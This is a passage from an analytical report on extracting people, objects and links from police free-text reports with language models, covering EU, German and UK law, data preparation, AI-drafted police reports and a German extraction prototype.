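Providers who claim the exemption avoid most of the duties in the table. They must still register the system and, before it goes on the market, write down which condition they rely on and why the system does no profiling. Regulators can demand this written assessment, but a suspect has no such right. Recital 59 of the Act acknowledges how hard it is for people under investigation to get meaningful information about such systems and to challenge their results in court.

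The main duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems on the Annex III list, the rules on classification, design and the conduct of providers and deployers now apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that installs a linking tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties take effect.

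The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The articles on registration and explanation are outside those sections and kept their original date. On paper, the taller man has had a right to an explanation since August 2026. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply until December 2027. A police lawyer would presumably argue that no system can be high-risk before then. A defence lawyer could answer that the right covers systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

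The 2026 regulation also made two smaller changes. It shortened the registration entry for exempted systems and widened the permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. That permission once covered only providers of high-risk systems but now extends, under strict conditions, to deployers and to other AI systems. A developer who considers an extraction tool low-risk can therefore no longer cite the lack of a permission in the Act as a reason for not testing the tool across ethnic groups.

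### The Law Enforcement Directive

These delays do not affect the Law Enforcement Directive, formally Directive (EU) 2016/680, which member states were required to write into national law years ago. The directive applies whenever police process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, so it covers the second system regardless of that system's risk class.

Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National law may authorise exceptions, but must then provide safeguards that include at least a right to human intervention. Such decisions may not be based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, without suitable protection. Article 11 also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination based on such data.

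The article is limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it appears not to cover a tool whose output an investigator reads before acting. But the EU's Court of Justice has already loosened that limit in a related field. In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, it held that a German credit agency's calculation of a score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation, which has a similar article for non-police bodies, and the reasoning may not carry over in full. Still, if officers routinely stop anyone whose record has a weapon flag, a court could find that the decision was made when the software set the flag.

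Article 25 requires automated systems to log at least six operations: collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure. For consultation and disclosure, the log must make it possible to establish the justification, date and time and, as far as possible, who looked at the data and who received it. The last extension for older systems to comply expired in May 2026. An extraction tool triggers several of these duties, since an analyst who corrects a link alters data and joining two reports combines data. The article does not clearly require a record of which model version proposed the link or how confident it was, so a log can satisfy the directive and still be of little use for investigating an extraction error.

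Article 7 of the EU Law Enforcement Directive requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, data based on facts from data based on personal assessments. Article 6 calls for a similar distinction between suspects, convicted people, victims and others such as witnesses. The preamble adds that the accuracy of a witness statement depends on whether someone made it, not on whether it is true. "Caller thinks the taller male had a knife" is therefore accurate even if he had no knife, but "taller male: knife" would be inaccurate. A labelling scheme that cannot mark a claim as suspicion makes the Article 7 duty harder to meet.

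### Germany's constitutional limit

For a German police force, the constitution may be a bigger obstacle than either European law. On 16 February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on provisions in Hesse and Hamburg that let police run automated analysis of their stored data. Hesse was already running such analyses thousands of times a year on its hessenDATA platform, built on software from the American company Palantir. The court held both provisions unconstitutional because they violated the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide how others use their data. It declared Hamburg's provision void and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to replace its own, which applied with restrictions in the meantime.

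The police had essentially argued that they were only making better use of data they lawfully held. The court accepted that some reuse is permissible but found that automated analysis can itself intrude on people, because joining records produces knowledge that no single record contains. The severity of the intrusion depends on the kind and amount of data and on the method of analysis. If the law leaves the data and methods largely unrestricted, police may use automated analysis only to protect particularly weighty interests, such as life or liberty, and only where there is at least an identifiable danger. Hesse and Hamburg had allowed it as a precaution against future crime, which is well below that threshold. A legislature that wants a lower threshold must restrict the data, the methods or both.

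The ruling closely fits the second system, because files on everyday incidents mention witnesses, complainants and bystanders as well as suspects, and extraction makes all of them searchable. The court was concerned that an analysis might lead police to take further measures against people with no involvement in a crime. It also held that police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards, since the workings of such systems are hard to trace. But it did not forbid linking data, and a tool confined to the files of one investigation, with fixed search functions, would intrude far less than one that searches everything a force has recorded.

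State legislatures have mostly responded by writing more detailed powers. Hesse revised its provision in summer 2023, Bavaria created a power in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg followed in November 2025. At the federal level, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, blocked a bill in October 2024 that would have allowed the Federal Criminal Police Office to use automated analysis. Since each power has its own limits on data and purpose, software that is lawful in one state may be unlawful in another. Developers should establish which state's law applies before they decide which reports the system may read.

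### The United Kingdom after 2025

British police forces work under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which originally followed the directive closely. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved away from the directive's rules on automated decisions and logs.

The old rule prohibited significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless the law required or authorised them. The new rule generally permits them, but keeps the prohibition for decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data, unless the person has explicitly consented or the law requires or authorises the decision. Where such decisions are allowed, the force must tell the person about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. It can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as avoiding prejudice to an investigation, but somebody must then reconsider the decision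 as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

The Act's most useful contribution is that a decision now counts as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement. Review by a sergeant who approves forty extracted links a minute may therefore not be enough to exempt a decision from the rules. Many decisions also stay under the stricter regime because police reports often mention ethnicity, health and sexual life, even though the change looks permissive.

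The Act removed the duty to log a justification when someone consults or discloses personal data. The log must still record the date and time and, as far as possible, the person's identity. Ministers argued that an officer who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity is unlikely to enter the true reason, and estimated that the bill would save 1.5 million police hours a year. They are probably right about dishonest officers, but a stated reason is more useful when the officer is honest. It can show an auditor, for example, that an analyst opened a man's record because of a link to a weapon that later proved false. British law also remains closer to EU law than the change suggests, because the EU directive's preamble allows the justification to be established from the identity of the person who consulted the data. British forces can still ask for reasons.

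Britain has no equivalent of Annex III, so no rule requires a police force to decide whether its extraction tool is high-risk or to disclose that it has one. In *Police use of AI*, written for the campaign group Liberty, Cardoso (2026) cites a map of more than 70 AI tools in use across England and Wales and calls for the government to give its new body, Police.AI, the powers of a regulator. One of the cases shows how badly voluntary classification can fail. Avon and Somerset Police had an ethics group to review its AI systems, but a 2023 records request revealed that the group had never met because the force had identified no model that raised ethical issues. Meanwhile, the force's joint programme with Bristol City Council had given risk scores to adults and children, and two of the models were later shut down as inaccurate or unfit for use.

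## Preparing free-text police reports for analysis

A police force can fall short of the European duty to separate facts from opinions while preparing reports, before a language model processes them. Preparation involves removing automatically generated entries, combining the separate updates on each incident, shortening long texts to fit the model's input limit and, if outsiders will see the reports, removing names. Each step discards information, and an analyst who sees only the finished record can't tell what was lost.

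Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, describe in unusual detail how they prepared police free text for analysis. They used 2,977 dispatch logs, covering three months in one district of an unnamed UK force. They prepared the logs for a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language, and used it to identify signs of mental ill health, drug misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. This task is classification rather than extraction, but an extraction system would have to process the same kind of text.

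### What makes the text noisy

Control-room staff and officers write these logs under pressure and develop their own shorthand. Colleagues in the same force can understand it, but software can misinterpret it. In British police usage, "NFA" can mean "no further action" or "no fixed abode", so a simple search for "NFA" to find homeless people could also return cases closed with no further action.

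The damage from misspellings is less obvious. Most current models break words into fragments learned in training, so "jacket" is probably one fragment while "jakcet" becomes several. A large model can usually recover the meaning from the surrounding words, but a keyword search can't, and a program that matches records by surname may treat one man as two people if his name is misspelt.

Different people also add overlapping updates about the same incident. In the Mill Street log, "Caller thinks the taller male had a knife" presumably came from the call handler and "No knife found" from an officer at the scene, but neither line names its author. Someone who read the log as one person's account would think the writer had suspected a knife and then changed their mind.

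System messages and form prompts sit between these entries. If every log contains the line "Weapons seen Y/N", a program that counts words will find weapons in every log. Officers also repeat text themselves. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, cite an observation from an American trial that officers already use "boilerplate prose". When an officer pastes a description from one report into the next, the two extracted records look like independent reports that agree, but the pasted text is not the separate intelligence that a B grade requires.

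Missing detail is harder to repair. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, attributes inconsistent recording and empty fields to time pressure and to differences in systems, training and policy across 43 forces. Officers may also record some groups more fully than others, which would create unfairness as well as noise. Relins and Birks compared the model's reading of logs with the flags that control-room staff had added for mental ill health. The model found no sign of mental ill health in the text of 121 of the 358 flagged logs, and it found strong evidence in 220 logs that had no flag. After reading some of these logs, the researchers concluded that model error did not fully explain the mismatches. Some flagged logs described prank calls or traffic incidents. The flag may be based on older records that the log does not repeat, and busy staff apply it unevenly. So if a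 log does not mention an illness, a weapon or an alibi, that is weak evidence that there was none.

Hedged statements, second-hand statements and negation pose the greatest danger to a suspect because their meaning can depend on a word or two. *Computational text analysis on unstructured police data* (Lukmanjaya, Halmich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 studies published between 2004 and 2024. Some of these studies represent a report as a "bag of words", a count of its words that ignores their order. This method represents "Knife found. No injuries" and "Injuries found. No knife" identically.

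An LLM takes account of word order, but it tends to infer more than the text supports. The model that Relins and Birks used treated hotel stays as signs of homelessness and hospital visits as signs of mental ill health. Neither they nor Maoro and Geierhos report a separate score for negated or hedged statements, so their results don't show how often "no knife" would be recorded as a knife.

### Removing machine entries and joining updates

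Relins and Birks first removed system-generated messages, automated tags and disposal records, which note how the police closed an incident, because they had no narrative value for a study of vulnerability. But in an intelligence system, the disposal record might be the only entry showing that officers took no action against Male 1. The log's header also matters because it gives the date, while the text says only "Sun". A cautious developer would move such entries into separate fields instead of deleting them.

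Many text-mining programs also delete *stop words*, very common words that supposedly carry little meaning. The English list in NLTK, one of the toolkits most used in the studies that Lukmanjaya and colleagues reviewed, includes "no" and "not". Deleting the words on this list changes "No knife found" in the Mill Street log to "knife found". Modern language models do not need this step, but a police force buying older software should ask whether it still deletes stop words.

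Next, Relins and Birks joined all entries with the same incident number into one narrative, so that an officer's later finding can be considered alongside a caller's earlier suspicion. This relies on staff assigning the numbers correctly. If two people ring about the same fight and each call gets its own log, the software treats them as two incidents. Unless the software also keeps the writer and time of each entry when it joins them, nobody can tell afterwards that the suspicion came from a member of the public and the finding from an officer, so nobody can grade either one.

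### Splitting long logs

The joined logs had a median length of 181 words, and the longest had 5,273. The data was too sensitive to send to an outside company's servers, so the researchers had to run their model on a single graphics card in a secure environment, and the model could process only a limited amount of text at once. They therefore split every log longer than 400 words, at a paragraph break if possible and otherwise at the end of a sentence or clause. This divided 576 logs, about 19%, into 1,449 segments, with the longest log split into 14. Including the logs left whole, there were 3,850 segments.

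The model judged each piece without seeing the others, and the incident received the highest level of evidence found in any of them. Relins and Birks accept that this could hide a sign of vulnerability spread across a log. They think it rarely did, because staff tend to record such things in brief factual statements. They suspect instead that splitting the logs made the model flag more incidents, but they could not test this.

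The same rule would work poorly for weapons. Suppose the Mill Street log were much longer, with the caller's suspicion in one piece and "No knife found" in the next. The first piece would count as evidence of a knife, and nothing in the second could lower the result. Splitting a log can also hide links between people. If the caller's description of a man in a black jacket is in one piece and "Male 1 (black jacket)" is in another, a program that reads one piece at a time cannot compare them. These problems affect the longest logs, which probably describe the most complicated incidents.

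Current models can read far more than 5,273 words at once, so a force that can afford to run one on its own machines does not need to split its logs. Other forces could let the pieces overlap, or check the extracted records against the whole log afterwards.

### Removing identifiers

The logs contained names, addresses and telephone numbers, which the force had to remove before researchers could take the text away. A program listed every word in the logs, and the researchers visited the force to check that the most frequent ones identified nobody. The program then blanked out every word that was not on the resulting list of approved words, removing 81,098 of 1,181,029 words (6.9%). The share removed from what people wrote was probably higher, because the total includes machine entries, which the researchers took out only after the redaction. Those entries use standard phrases that are common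 enough for most of their words to have been approved.

This kind of filter helps protect privacy because it deletes even surnames that nobody anticipated. It also deletes other rare words that matter in police work, such as the name of an unusual weapon, a new street name for a drug, and most misspellings. Common words such as "no" survive, so a log may record that officers found no [blank]. In the Mill Street log, "knife" and "black jacket" would probably remain. "2330" might be deleted because any specific time appears infrequently, and the log would then lose the detail that could clear Male 1.

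Blanks also make people indistinguishable, because different surnames leave the same gap. Replacing each name with a consistent label, such as "Person A", would avoid this, but it requires finding the names first. One tool for anonymising Spanish hate-crime reports, included in the review by Lukmanjaya and colleagues, reached an F1 of 0.93 on police text. That is a good score, but even a few missed names could expose a victim.

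Relins and Birks acknowledge that redaction may have removed context that pointed to vulnerability, and that their model might perform differently on complete text. The problem is worse for an intelligence tool. Outside developers would have built and tested it on reports with the names removed, but a police force would run it on unredacted reports because names are much of the information analysts need.

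### Why results on press releases may not carry over

Maoro and Geierhos needed almost none of this preparation. They downloaded 405,560 press releases from presseportal.de, where German police forces publish them, labelled about 750 by hand, and gave the text to their models unmodified.

| | UK dispatch logs | German press releases |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Several call handlers and officers per incident | Police press staff, writing for the public |
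| Time of writing | During the incident | Afterwards, and mostly about closed incidents |
| Names and addresses | Common until redaction | No personal names |
| Collection | 2,977 logs from one district | 405,560 releases from forces across Germany |
| Preparation | Redaction, cleaning, joining, splitting | None before the text reached the models |

The press officers had in effect already prepared the text, settling on one version of events and spelling out the abbreviations before each release came out. A model trained on such text learns from finished accounts, whereas a log often contains several unfinished ones that conflict. The labels also reflect the source. A standard German NER model found hardly any names of people in the releases, so Maoro and Geierhos replaced the usual person label with one for phrases such as "the perpetrator". They warn against adopting their labels uncritically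 for other text, and expect new kinds of text to need revised labels and new training data.

Some of what a model learns from one set of police reports can carry over to another. Relins and Birks trained their model on reports of street encounters from Boston and ran it on the British logs. They checked its output by hand and found no errors they could attribute to American English. But Boston officers' notes are much closer to a dispatch log than a press release is, and the researchers could not separate the effect of changing country from the effects of redaction and using a small model. Before relying on the German prototype's scores, a force would need to label a sample of its own logs and repeat the test on them.

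In 19 of the 61 studies that Lukmanjaya and colleagues reviewed, researchers reported insufficient or inconsistent training data. In ten studies, they questioned whether their results would hold on other data, and in four they mentioned possible bias from the uneven quality of police reports. These counts include only the problems that researchers reported, so the true numbers are probably higher.

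Most of the studies nevertheless reported moderate to high performance. Lukmanjaya and colleagues suspect that publication bias partly explains this, since weak results are less likely to be published. The evidence is also narrower than 61 studies would suggest, because 26 of the papers share data sources with others, and all 11 from Australia used two datasets from a single state.

Some good scores also depend on which records the researchers excluded. A Korean study of 15 million call logs dropped about 1.8 million because they had fewer than nine characters. This was reasonable for research, but a police force can't ignore one call in eight because the log is short. Lukmanjaya and colleagues ask future authors to report the length of their texts, the number of distinct words and the stop-word list they used. These details would at least let a buyer judge how closely the test data resemble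 its own.

Only three of the 61 studies used LLMs, so the review is a poor guide to current models, but the problem persists in more recent work. CREST reported that a model for filling in missing fields from officers' short notes did worse on values that were rare in its training data and confused categories with similar meanings.

### Reports that software has drafted

All of this assumes that a person wrote the report. Since 2024, a growing number of American police forces have used software such as Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, to turn camera audio into a draft. The officer fills in some blanks, edits the text and submits it. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that a police report is often the only official record of an incident, so there may be nothing to reveal a mistake in it.

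Forces buy these tools mainly to save time. Axon advertised one Colorado department's claim that Draft One had cut report-writing time by 82%. That figure came from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*. *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that officers with the software wrote no faster than those without it. Ian Adams, who led the trial, told KQED that it covered "one agency, about one outcome at one point in time". Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the software after three months. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that checking the drafts had used up much of the time saved.

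Report quality matters more for extraction. In a later experiment, summarised by the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, 92 police supervisors rated 80 reports without knowing that software had drafted 20 of them. They could not identify the AI-drafted reports and saw no reliable difference in overall quality. But they rated the AI-drafted reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th.

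That result needs some caution because accuracy was one of five ratings, and its p-value of 0.038 would not survive a strict correction for testing all five. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, not whether it matched the recording. Axon's own blind study, *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024), had 24 reviewers and was more favourable. It reports better terminology and coherence than in officers' own narratives, and similar completeness, neutrality and objectivity, but accuracy is not among the qualities it lists.

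The British evidence comes from Hertfordshire, where a different tool drafted witness statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found small errors and omissions in the drafts, including *hallucinations*, content that the software had invented. The drafts also used words that witnesses would not normally use, although a statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words. Experienced officers wrote better statements than the tool did, but officers who struggled with writing found it helpful. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird tested only the first version and expected the second to do better.

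An officer can also cause the distortion deliberately. In *R v Gibson*, decided in September 2026, the Court of Appeal in London considered a victim's statement that an officer had produced by giving an interview transcript to Microsoft Copilot. The officer had asked for a text that would "make a judge or reader weep" and secure the highest sentence. As Dolan and Hill (2026) explain in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, the court called this "deplorable" but did not change the sentence, because the sentencing judge had relied only on facts the victim had given in interview. Nothing would lead a program that extracts spans from the statement to separate the facts from the rhetoric as that judge did.

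By June 2026, police forces in England and Wales had been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements (IBTimes UK, *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, 2026). Thorne's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) links the pause to concerns about accuracy and provenance.

### How a drafting error becomes an extracted fact

Suppose an officer is wearing a camera at the Crown when a bystander says, "I never saw him with a knife." Traffic noise covers the word "never". The transcript reads "I saw him with a knife", and the drafting software writes that a witness saw Male 1 with a knife. The officer signs the report at the end of a long shift. Extraction software then marks "Male 1" and "knife" and links them.

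The extraction software has made no mistake. In a test, people would label the sentence the same way, and the link would count as a true positive, because precision and recall measure how well the output matches the report, not the event. An analyst who checks the link against the source sentence will find that they agree. Only someone who goes back to the recording can see the error, and the record gives analysts no reason to do that.

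A true detail can also mislead if the report misstates who observed it. An Oklahoma City sergeant told the Associated Press (2024) that a draft had included the colour of a suspects' car, which another officer had mentioned and the sergeant did not remember hearing. The COPS Office, part of the US Justice Department, reports that users of the software praise drafts for capturing speech the officer missed. But if the finished report presents the colour as the sergeant's own observation, second-hand information will appear first-hand. Under British source grading, its grade would rise from B or C to A, and an analyst would trust it more than anyone at the scene had reason to.

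### Laws on disclosure and first drafts

California's Senate Bill 524, which the governor signed in October 2025, gave police agencies until 1 January 2026 to adopt a policy on AI-drafted reports. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *SB 524*, such a report must name every AI program used and state prominently: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft as long as it keeps the final report. EFF explains that this lets a judge or defence lawyer see which words came from the software.

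The law firm LCW adds that the software must keep an audit trail showing who used it, who edited the report and which footage it drew on, and that an AI draft does not count as the officer's statement. LCW also takes the law to require agencies to keep all drafts, whereas the legislative analysis mentions only the first. If an officer generated three drafts and edited the third, the first would be a poor guide to what the software contributed. EFF had complained that Draft One left no way to tell whether it had interpreted the same audio differently from one attempt to the next. EFF names Utah as another state passing laws on these tools.

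Such rules help only when people admit to using the software. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven’t approved?*, describes staff who tidy up narratives with a free chatbot on a personal phone, and found no American rule on this above the level of the individual agency. A developer therefore can't assume that a report without a disclosure is a person's own work.

Preparing a report for analysis may remove even an honest disclosure that AI helped write it. California lets agencies print the disclosure on every page, but a cleaning program removes such repeated sentences as machine text. The program should first copy the disclosure into a separate field, with links to the recording and the first draft, so that an analyst who later sees Male 1 connected to a knife knows to listen to the audio.

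## Extracting people, places, objects and the links between them

Once the text is ready, software can mark the people, places and objects in a report and work out which of them belong together, as trainee analysts do with a pencil. Developers can write rules for this by hand, train a model on reports that people have labelled, or ask a generative language model to write the finished record. The choice affects how many mistakes the software makes and how easily somebody can trace a mistake to its cause. Maoro and Geierhos mostly used trained models, and their prototype shows in detail how software turns a report into a chart and where it can record a suspicion as a fact.

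### Rules written by hand

A typical rule combines a fixed phrase with a slot that any word from a list can fill. *Characteristics of domestic violence perpetrators with dementia from police records* describes such rules for reports from New South Wales, Australia. One rule matches the phrase "person of interest is suffering from" followed by any term from a dictionary of mental illnesses.

*Automated Analysis of Domestic Violence Police Reports to Explore Abuse Types* (Karystianis, Adily and colleagues, 2019) used the same approach on reports from the same force. The team wrote 64 rules and 22 dictionaries to find 44 types of abuse and 17 types of injury. The dictionaries include misspellings, such as "assalting", and police shorthand, such as "pinop" for a person in need of protection. The team wrote the rules from 200 reports and tested them on another 100, where F1 was 0.90 for abuse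 and 0.86 for injuries, then ran them over 492,393 reports. Because the text named victims, the team did all the processing at police headquarters. Rules suit this restriction because they run on an ordinary computer and send no data outside.

The method's great advantage is that anyone who disputes an output can find the exact rule behind it, but the rules cover only the wording their writers foresaw. F1 for injuries was 0.95 on the first 100 reports the team had studied, almost a tenth higher than on new ones. The output also lacks detail, because the software reduces "punch", "punched" and "punching" to a single tag for the whole report. That is enough for public health statistics but does not give an investigator the order of events.

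*Natural Language Processing and e-Government* (Ku, Iriberri and Leroy, 2008) describes an older American system that combined rules with 88 word lists. Precision was 0.96 and recall 0.83 on police narratives, and both were lower on witnesses' own accounts. In the paper's example, a victim reports that a suspect with a gun entered a small grocery store and demanded money. The system outputs five separate phrases: "victim", "suspect", "possession of gun", "small grocery store" and "demanded money". Because the output omits "reported", it no longer shows that this is one person's account, a problem that comes up again with the Mill Street log.

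Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology for Policing*, keep much more of each sentence. Working with the police in Rochester, New York, they processed 450 property crime reports. A parser first turns each sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, in a notation called Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR). Rules then map the graph to an ontology, a fixed vocabulary of events, things and roles. Every resulting fact is linked to its source sentence.

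AMR would represent the knife claim in "Caller thinks the taller male had a knife" as the content of the caller's thought, and would mark "No knife found" as negated. The mapping rules would determine whether the final record kept the attribution or the negation. The chain is also harder to inspect than it looks, because the parser is itself a trained model, with a published score of 83.7% on a standard measure. Srbinovska and colleagues report that 54.1% of extracted events had a confidence score above 0.80, but these scores measure the software's certainty, not its accuracy. In a short human review, agreement was complete on how incidents began and what was stolen, but lower on forced entry.

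### Models trained on labelled text

Instead of writing rules, a developer can train a program to learn patterns from many labelled examples. Researchers at the University of Arizona tried this early, in *Extracting Meaningful Entities from Police Narrative Reports* (2002). According to Ku and colleagues, the Arizona system combined a neural network with word lists, but its precision was below 70% and its recall below 50% on addresses and personal property. Officers write addresses in many different ways, and almost anything can be personal property.

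Results can vary as sharply within one system. Carnaz, Nogueira and colleagues, in *An Automated System for Criminal Police Reports Analysis*, trained a statistical model on 4.6 million words from a Brazilian website and tested it on four real Portuguese police documents totalling 96 pages. F1 was 0.95 for people and 0.96 for places, but 0.39 for organisations, because the model missed nearly three in four of them. Two rival systems did even worse on organisations. Four documents are too few to predict how the model would perform on others, but the low score for organisations is a concern for anyone investigating companies or gangs.

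Finding a name is also easier than determining the person's role. Lukmanjaya and colleagues list a study of 3,083 reports from Fortaleza, Brazil, in which software had to distinguish victims from their parents and others involved, and the place of death from the place of residence. The software's F1 score was 0.66.

Most recent work of this kind starts from an *encoder* model such as BERT, which reads the whole text and represents each word, or fragment of a word, as a list of numbers that reflects its context. The encoder has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, so a developer can *fine-tune* it (train it further) on a fairly small set of labelled reports. A model that only labels words cannot add a name that is missing from the report, although it can wrongly link two names that are there. It records exactly which words it marked but gives no reason for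 marking them, so a critic can locate an error without being able to explain it.

### Generative models

With a generative model, the developer describes the record wanted, perhaps with an example, and the model writes the completed record. *How LLMs Made the Police Records Access Project Possible* (2025) describes how the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) used such models to extract dates, incident types and case details for a searchable public database of police records. The project also used these details to compare the disclosed cases with other state databases and estimate how complete the disclosure was.

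Prompts alone may not be enough for specialised police text. Xing and Chen (2024), in *Entity Extraction of Key Elements in 110 Police Reports*, tested small open models on reports of calls to 110, the Chinese police emergency number. Better prompts improved F1 by about 3%, and fine-tuning by 10% to 50%. Doubling the training data with ChatGPT's help added another 4%. Finally, the researchers used ChatGPT to align the extracted items, which a police force could do only if it were free to send those items to an outside company.

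A later Chinese study compared a small model with much larger ones. Shen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Adapted Pipeline for Structured Information Extraction from Police Incident Announcements*, had people fill in 15 fields for each of 4,933 police announcements from the social network Weibo. They used these to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, by a cheap method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For each adapted weight matrix W₀, LoRA leaves the original numbers alone and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product is added to the result:

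Output = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many. This is why a university or police force can adapt such a model on modest hardware.

The small model named the right province in 95.5% of announcements and the right city in 85.7%. The best of five larger models, which included GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 90.7% and 81.8%. The small model and the best larger ones all scored about 98% on whether anyone had died. The small model scored only 71% on whether a case had serious social impact, which is a matter of judgement, compared with 92% for the best larger model.

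This does not show that small models interpret police text better. The large models received only instructions and a few examples, whereas the small one was trained on thousands of forms completed by the same annotators and could learn their habits. Shen and colleagues found the models' descriptions of how a crime was committed more detailed and more faithful to the source than the annotators', yet the large models scored badly on that field because their wording differed from the annotators'. Stronger models have also since replaced the large ones tested. The study does show that a model small enough to run inside a police building can extract plain facts well.

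The form is more suspect than the model. It records deaths, injuries and losses as true or false, with no value for "unknown", and its blank example is filled in with false and zero. An announcement that denies any injuries therefore produces the same record as one that never mentions them. A form like this would have to record the Mill Street knife as either true or false.

### Choosing a method

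| | Hand-written rules | Fine-tuned encoder | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good on wording the authors foresaw | Good on common, clear labels; uneven on vague ones | Good on plain facts; can add content that the report lacks |
| Labelled reports | A few hundred, plus expert time to write rules | Several hundred, labelled word by word | None for prompting alone; thousands in the Chinese fine-tuning study |
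| Running cost | Very low | Moderate; a graphics card helps | Higher; a strong graphics card or a supplier's fee |
| Secrecy | Stays on site | Stays on site | Small models stay on site; many of the strongest run on a supplier's servers |
| Traceability | The words and the rule | The words, but no reason | Neither, unless the record must quote its source |

A project that saves on labels by using prompts alone still has to produce some for testing.

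The methods work well together. A rule is the obvious choice for number plates and telephone numbers, which follow fixed patterns, and an encoder or a small generative model can handle the rest. If a force uses a generative model, it should make the model copy out the supporting text, so that a simple search can confirm that the report contains it. The quotation must be a full sentence. A search would find "had a knife" in the Mill Street log, but that quotation leaves out the important word, which comes four words earlier.

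### The German prototype: crime types and spans

Maoro and Geierhos combined two encoders with a rule-based library. They labelled 758 of their 405,560 press releases with crime types and 751 with spans and links, so the training data for each task came from less than 0.2% of the archive. The archive is also uneven by region, with 116,048 releases from North Rhine-Westphalia alone.

The software first assigns crime types to the whole report, and one report can have several. A German version of BERT reached an F1 of 0.99 for drugs, 0.86 for weapons, 0.80 for danger to life and limb, and 0.66 for everything else. Only 36 reports in the test set involved weapons, and with a recall of 0.86, the model missed about five of them. Drugs appear in 414 of the 758 labelled reports, which seems far too many for a random sample of police news. The researchers may have selected reports for these crimes.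 If so, the scores could change on a police force's usual mix of reports.

The next step is to find spans. The table gives the seven labels, the number of examples people marked, and the F1 score for the first token of a span, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The last column shows the scheme applied by hand to the Mill Street log.

| Label | What it marks | Examples | F1, first token | In the Mill Street log |
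|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSON-REFERENCE | A word or phrase for a person or group | 9,443 | 0.92 | Caller (twice), males, one, male, Male 1, he |
| COUNT | A number or counting word | 5,402 | 0.86 | two |
| OBJECT | A relevant thing | 5,248 | 0.86 | jacket (twice), knife (twice) |
| PROPERTY | A colour, size, age or other description | 4,492 | 0.70 | black (twice), taller |
| LOCATION | A place, exact or vague | 3,667 | 0.76 | the Crown, Mill St |
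| TIME | A time or date | 2,332 | Rule-based, no score given | Sun 2310, 2330 |
| ORGANIZATION | A company or public body | 1,556 | 0.93 | None |

The dataset also has an eighth label, PERSON, for actual names, but Maoro and Geierhos left it out of the training because its 63 examples were too few to be useful.

A model that labels one token at a time needs a way to show where each span starts and stops. The prototype uses *begin-inside-outside tagging*. B marks the first token of a span, I marks any further token in it, and O marks a token outside every span. If each word is one token, "the Crown on Mill St" becomes:

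| the | Crown | on | Mill | St |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-LOCATION | I-LOCATION | O | B-LOCATION | I-LOCATION |

The B tag is needed to separate adjacent spans with the same label. If the log contained "the Crown Mill St", only the B on "Mill" would show that "the Crown" and "Mill St" were two places.

The number of examples doesn't explain the scores. ORGANIZATION has the fewest examples and the best result, while PROPERTY has almost three times as many and the worst. Precision on the first tokens of PROPERTY was 0.63, so more than a third of the descriptions the model started were absent from the human labels or began at a different word. Presumably it is harder to agree on what counts as a description than on what counts as a company. Places are hard because the label covers vague phrases as well as street names. The model did better on the later tokens of a place (0.83) than on the first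 (0.76), which suggests that it often found the place but misjudged where the phrase began. Losing the first word can change the location an investigator reads, for example from "behind the Crown" to "the Crown".

A library called duckling, rather than the model, processes times. It matches patterns such as "Sunday morning" and converts them to standard dates. For relative expressions like "yesterday", it counts from the time of publication.

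### The German prototype: links and the final graph

A list of spans doesn't show who had the knife. The third step therefore looks for five kinds of relationship:

| Relationship | Meaning | Examples | F1 | In the Mill Street log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COREF | Two mentions refer to the same person or thing | 8,627 | 0.85 | Male 1 and he |
| BELONGSTO | An object belongs to a person, or a description applies to something | 8,129 | 0.74 | knife and the taller male |
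| COUNTS | A number applies to people or things | 4,504 | 0.97 | two and males |
| STAY | A person or organisation was at a place, or somewhere at a time | 4,010 | 0.55 | males and the Crown |
| CONTAINS | One thing, place or group includes another | 3,484 | 0.52 | males and one |

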